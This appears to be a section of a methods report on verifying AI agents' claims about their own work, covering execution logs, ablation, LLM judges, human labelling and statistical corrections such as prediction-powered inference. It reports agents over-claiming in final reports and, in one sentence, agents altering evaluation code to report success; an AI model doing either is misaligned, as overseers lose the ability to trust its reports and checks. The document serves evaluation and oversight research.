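Adding weaker judges can increase the variety of errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three best judges alone reached 93.3%. The leading models were much less accurate on a second dataset, about the safety of responses. There the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the same three judges.

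Extra votes on the same items can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues tested whether ten judges preferred one set of responses to another, using samples of 100 pairs. The difference was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they treated the 1,000 votes in each sample as independent observations, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

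If the judges lack a piece of evidence or follow a faulty rubric, another judge with the same inputs will mostly repeat the error. A different kind of check can catch more of these errors. Besides the LLM judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a program that searches an agent's result files for each reported number. The program accepts a number only if its labels in the file match the words around it in the paper, and match them better than the labels of nearby values do. The program missed almost half of the traceable claims, but it made different mistakes from the LLM judge. Of 35 claims that the annotators couldn't trace to the right result, the LLM judge accepted 11, the program accepted 6, and both accepted only one. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about two. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were traceable, compared with 89% of the claims that each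 method accepted alone.

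## How should agents' reports be checked, and what should be published with the result?

Researchers should check each claim in an agent's report against the strongest evidence they can practically get for that kind of claim. An execution log settles most claims about actions, and ablation can settle many claims about what the agent used. LLM judges can label the remaining claims, with people labeling a random sample to estimate how often the judges are wrong. This order minimizes the number of verdicts that depend on a judge.

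Researchers need to decide what the result is for before they start checking reports. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) puts this decision first, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, explain that the purpose determines which errors matter. If the aim is to find rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, missed cases are serious, but false alarms do little harm because people can quickly dismiss them. If the aim is to measure an over-claim rate, both kinds of error distort the rate.

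### Split the report into single claims

Suppose the shop agent writes, "I read every file and followed the style guide." The log shows that it didn't read every file, but not whether it followed the style guide. A single verdict would hide which part was false, so the researcher should list the two claims separately, marking the claim about reading as an action and the claim about the style guide as a use.

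The rule for splitting reports into claims also affects the over-claim rate. If an agent opens 200 of 240 files and reports that it read them all, the rate is 100% if the statement counts as one claim and 17% if it counts as a separate claim for each file. Either count can be useful, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. They also need a separate category for reports that don't mention unread files. If a model splits the reports, a person should compare some of its lists of claims with the original reports, since later checks can't catch a claim that the model left out.

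### Check actions against a protected log

The log should be kept where the agent can't change it, because agents under evaluation have sometimes altered the evaluation code to report success regardless of how they performed. It should also cover every way the agent can act, including through subagents.

A program can then check many claims without a judge, and it always gives the same verdict when it applies the same rule to the same log. Some claims are about the order of actions as well as whether they happened. "I ran the tests after my last edit" is false if the agent ran the tests and then edited the code again. Elkoussy and Perez's rule language for AgentLTL can express such conditions, for example that every call of one kind must be followed by a call of another kind.

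Kirgis and colleagues argue more broadly that no evaluation of agents is credible without log analysis, because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how the agent got its result. Their main example is the airline part of τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service. They examined the logs of 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy about four times as often.

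The search for faulty tasks began with those that almost every model failed, so it was more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Still, the example shows that outcomes alone can mislead. Kirgis and colleagues also address the objection that large-scale log analysis needs LLM judges, which may be as unreliable as the agents they assess. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task. This answer is good for actions, which the log records, but weaker for claims about use, which researchers can't settle from the log of a single run. They still need the log for those claims, because it contains the saved inputs needed to rerun the agent.

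### Link each claim to its evidence

Long logs are hard to check by hand, and some tools now connect each claim to the relevant part of the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results unchanged. A model then groups these records into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final message and follow the links back to the files and commands behind it.

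In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Its code passed a first round of tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, changed its code, and added another test. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the links showed which test had covered which behaviour. The case studies illustrate what a reviewer can look up, but they don't measure whether reviewers catch more false claims this way.

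The links are also less reliable than the records, because the program copies the records by fixed rules but a model infers the links. The paper therefore calls the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth". This matters especially for claims about use, because a "uses" link means only that a step took a file as input. An "informs" link makes the causal claim that one piece of evidence shaped a later step, but the model infers this from the text of a single run. If the style guide looks influential, the model may draw the same mistaken link that the agent made in its report.

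Linking claims to evidence can still help people decide what to check first, but a count of the claims an AI agent flags would be a poor estimate of the over-claim rate. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) paired each of 2,335 claims from fact-checking and scientific datasets with a packet of evidence and had an AI agent label how the two were related. The agent flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that were contradicted, lacked evidence or had mixed evidence, but it also flagged 295 of the 900 supported ones. About 81% of its flags were right. If only one claim in ten had been faulty, about 23% would have been right at the same error rates.

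### Test a random sample of claims about use

Researchers should draw a random sample of the claims about use that the log can't rule out, and ablate the item in each claim. The sample has to be random because a rate from hand-picked claims applies only to those claims, and researchers tend to pick suspicious ones.

For 200 claims, running the agent 20 times with each item and 20 times without it takes 8,000 reruns. Twenty reruns per condition are enough to detect large effects but not to show that an item had no effect. If the output changes in 25% of reruns whether or not the item is there, the 95% confidence interval for the effect extends about 27 percentage points on either side of zero, so a sizeable effect can't be ruled out. With 100 reruns per condition, it extends about 12 points.

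A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove an over-claim. Researchers should decide beforehand the largest effect they will count as non-use, and count a claim as false only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger. They should record a claim as undetermined if the interval includes both zero and effects above that threshold. If two files contain the same information, researchers should remove both before rejecting a claim about either.

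### Show judges the evidence

Judges can label claims that are impractical to test by ablation, but they need more than the agent's account. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges with and without the source material that an answer was supposed to follow. On one set of labelled claims, the judges' balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Every judge did better with the source than any judge did without it, even though their prices differed at least tenfold.

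One of their examples shows why. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost. A judge shown only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a price range.

Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of their ability to find errors, while mixing the source with ten irrelevant documents lowered that ability by 2 to 5 points. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring judges to support each complaint with a citation reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

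A model judging an agent's claim to have used an item should see the item's content, the agent's output and the relevant steps between them. Researchers should leave out the agent's closing message unless the claim can't be understood without it, because confident wording can sway a judge. The judge's labels will still need correcting.

### Have people label a random sample

People should label a random sample of the claims that the judges label, without seeing the judges' verdicts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a good example. A script with a fixed random seed drew 135 items for each type of score, and the experts' sheets showed neither the judge's label nor the name of the model that wrote the answer. The sample had equal numbers from each model and was spread across the judge's labels to include borderline cases. The paper acknowledges that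 the resulting agreement describes this sample, not the whole benchmark. To estimate a rate for all claims from a sample like this, researchers have to weight each group by its share of all claims.

Unclear cases should stay in the sample. Suppose people reject 90 of 200 claims, accept 90 and can't decide about 20. Dropping the undecided claims gives a rejection rate of 50%, but the true rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. The undecided claims are also likely to be the hardest for judges, so leaving them out would make the judges look better than they are.

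Researchers shouldn't use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions. Arawjo warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) that even informal adjustments after looking at disagreements will fit the judge to those items and make its errors seem smaller. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition a study compares.

### Combine many judge labels with a few human ones

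Researchers often check a judge against people, report good agreement, and then analyse the judge's labels as if they were correct, which can produce false findings. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, but tests on its uncorrected labels found a difference between two identical conditions about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to correct the judge's rate. Let $A$ be 1 if the judge rejects a claim and 0 if it accepts it, and let $H$ be the same for a person. The judge labels $N$ claims, and both the judge and a person label $n$ others. The estimated over-claim rate is

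$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - A_j\right).$$

The first term is the judge's rejection rate on the large set. The second is the average difference between the person's verdicts and the judge's, which estimates how far the judge's rate is from the rate people would give. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased for independent samples of any size from the same population.

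Suppose a judge rejects 32% of 2,000 claims, and a person and the judge both label 200 more. The two rejection rates match those in Khan's experiment, but the counts are invented:

| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejects | 58 | 40 | 98 |
| Person accepts | 6 | 96 | 102 |
| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

The person rejected 40 claims that the judge accepted, and the judge rejected 6 that the person accepted. The correction is $(40 - 6)/200 = 17$ points, so the estimate is 49%. Its variance is

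$$\frac{\text{Var}(A)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-A)}{n} = \frac{0.218}{2000} + \frac{0.201}{200} \approx 0.00111,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of ±6.5 points. The 200 human labels alone give 49% ± 6.9 points. To get from 6.9 to 6.5 with human labels alone, the researcher would need about 224 of them, so 2,000 judge labels have saved only about 25 human ones.

A refined version saves more by giving the judge less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight for the judge's contribution, which is

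$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(H,A)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(A)}.$$

In the example it is 0.56, so the estimate is the human rate plus 0.56 times the result of subtracting the judge's rate on the small set from its rate on the large set. If the judge had rejected 36% of the 2,000 claims instead of 32%, the estimate would have risen from 49% to about 51%, whereas the plain version would have given 53%.

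| Method | Estimate | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 49% ± 6.9 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 49% ± 6.5 points | 224 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 49% ± 5.8 points | 284 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 49% ± 10.7 points | 84 |

The judge's raw rate would be 32% ± 2.0 points, which is the most precise result of all and far from the human rate.

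The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst because it uses the 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and leaves out the fact that people rejected 49% of those claims. It has an advantage when the labelled claims come from a different set than the claims under study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it remains unbiased if the over-claim rate differs between the two sets but the judge's error rates don't, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. Prediction-powered inference doesn't have this problem when the labelled claims are a random sample of the claims under study. To compare several agents, researchers need labelled claims from each one, because the judge may make different errors on each.

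All these methods correct the judge towards the reference labels, which may themselves be wrong. In the example, 49% is an estimate of the share of claims that people would reject. If the question is about causal use, ablation results should replace $H$ in the formula. Otherwise, any influence that both people and judges miss in the record will remain an error in the corrected rate.

### How many labels can a judge save?

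Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels. However many claims the judge labels, the human labels can't become worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the labels and draws the human sample uniformly at random. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.33, so the multiplier is at most 1.48 and the 200 labels could never be worth more than about 297.

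Their best-known result is that the multiplier can't exceed two if the judge's agreement with the correct labels is at least 50% and no higher than the evaluated model's own score. For example, if 95% of an agent's claims are true and a judge labels 90% of them correctly, the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. This result doesn't apply to the worked example, where the judge matches the person on 77% of claims but only 51% of the agent's claims are true. The stricter limit of 1.48 still applies there.

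An LLM judge and a person who both accept most claims will often agree by chance, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If the correlation between their labels is zero, the judge's labels don't help estimate how often agents' claims are true.

Later studies report larger savings, but for judges whose labels correlate more strongly with people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that with a $\rho^2$ of 0.7 and 2,000 judge labels, 65 human labels can be as informative as 200. Dorner and colleagues' limit of two covers cases where $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the two results are consistent. By Kim's formula, the judge in the worked example would never reduce the 200 human labels below about 135, however many claims it labelled. In Arawjo's simulations, judges became worthwhile at a $\rho^2$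 of about 0.4, where the human labels were worth roughly 1.5 times their number. Below 0.2, the gain was too small to count on. For yes-or-no labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that with a perfect judge, researchers would need almost no human sampling. But human preferences are noisy, so no judge can reproduce them exactly, and some human sampling is still necessary.

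Researchers can also need fewer human labels if people label more of the types of claim on which the judge is less reliable. Kim finds that this reduces the number of human labels by up to 12.9% when the difference in reliability is large, and by barely 2% when it is moderate. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports substantial gains in a study of student essays, where the researchers grouped the essays by the model's scores before choosing which ones people would mark. Both methods require researchers to know each group's sampling rate and to weight the results accordingly.

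### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of labels for each agent and judge, with a separate row and column for unclear cases. Readers can calculate kappa, sensitivity, specificity and $\rho^2$ from the table, but they can't recover the table from any one of those figures. A paper should also give the over-claim rate with all unclear cases counted as true and again with all of them counted as false.

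Each published rate needs a stated denominator. Smyth and colleagues do this well for misleading reports. They give undisclosed gaps and false claims of full coverage as shares of both all runs and incomplete runs. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 made 48 false claims of full coverage, which is 48% of its runs but 64% of its incomplete runs.

Confidence intervals should include the uncertainty in both the human labels and the judge's labels. They should also account for claims from the same report tending to be true or false together. Fiedler recalculates the results on many random resamples of the data, drawn in units that match the study's design. For agents' reports, that means resampling whole reports rather than single claims. The intervals in the worked example assume independent claims and would be too narrow if the 200 claims came from only a few reports.

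Arawjo's checklist adds the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. It also includes how the researchers chose the items that people labelled, who those people were, how often they agreed with each other, and which correction the researchers applied. The version matters because an updated judge may make different errors. If it does, the old human labels can correct its rate only after the new judge labels the same claims.

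Finally, researchers should decide before they see the labels what weak agreement will prevent them from concluding. Without such a rule, they can easily call a kappa of 0.46 "moderate" and publish the result they had planned. A rule might look like this:

| Finding in the labelled sample | What the authors will not claim |
|---|---|
| $\rho^2$ between judge and reference is below 0.2 | Any rate based on the judge's labels |
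| Two people agree less than a minimum set in advance | Any over-claim rate based on human labels |
| The judge's accuracy clearly differs between agents | A ranking based on its uncorrected labels |
| Unclear cases could reverse a comparison | That one agent over-claims more than the other |

The 0.2 threshold comes from Arawjo's simulations, and a study with different aims might need a stricter one. If people can't agree, the rubric probably doesn't define over-claiming clearly enough, and a better judge won't fix that.

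Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, most with a numerical threshold for success. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction but only 32 met the threshold, and the paper lists every failure. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so readers have to trust that the list is complete, whereas a public registration would let them check.
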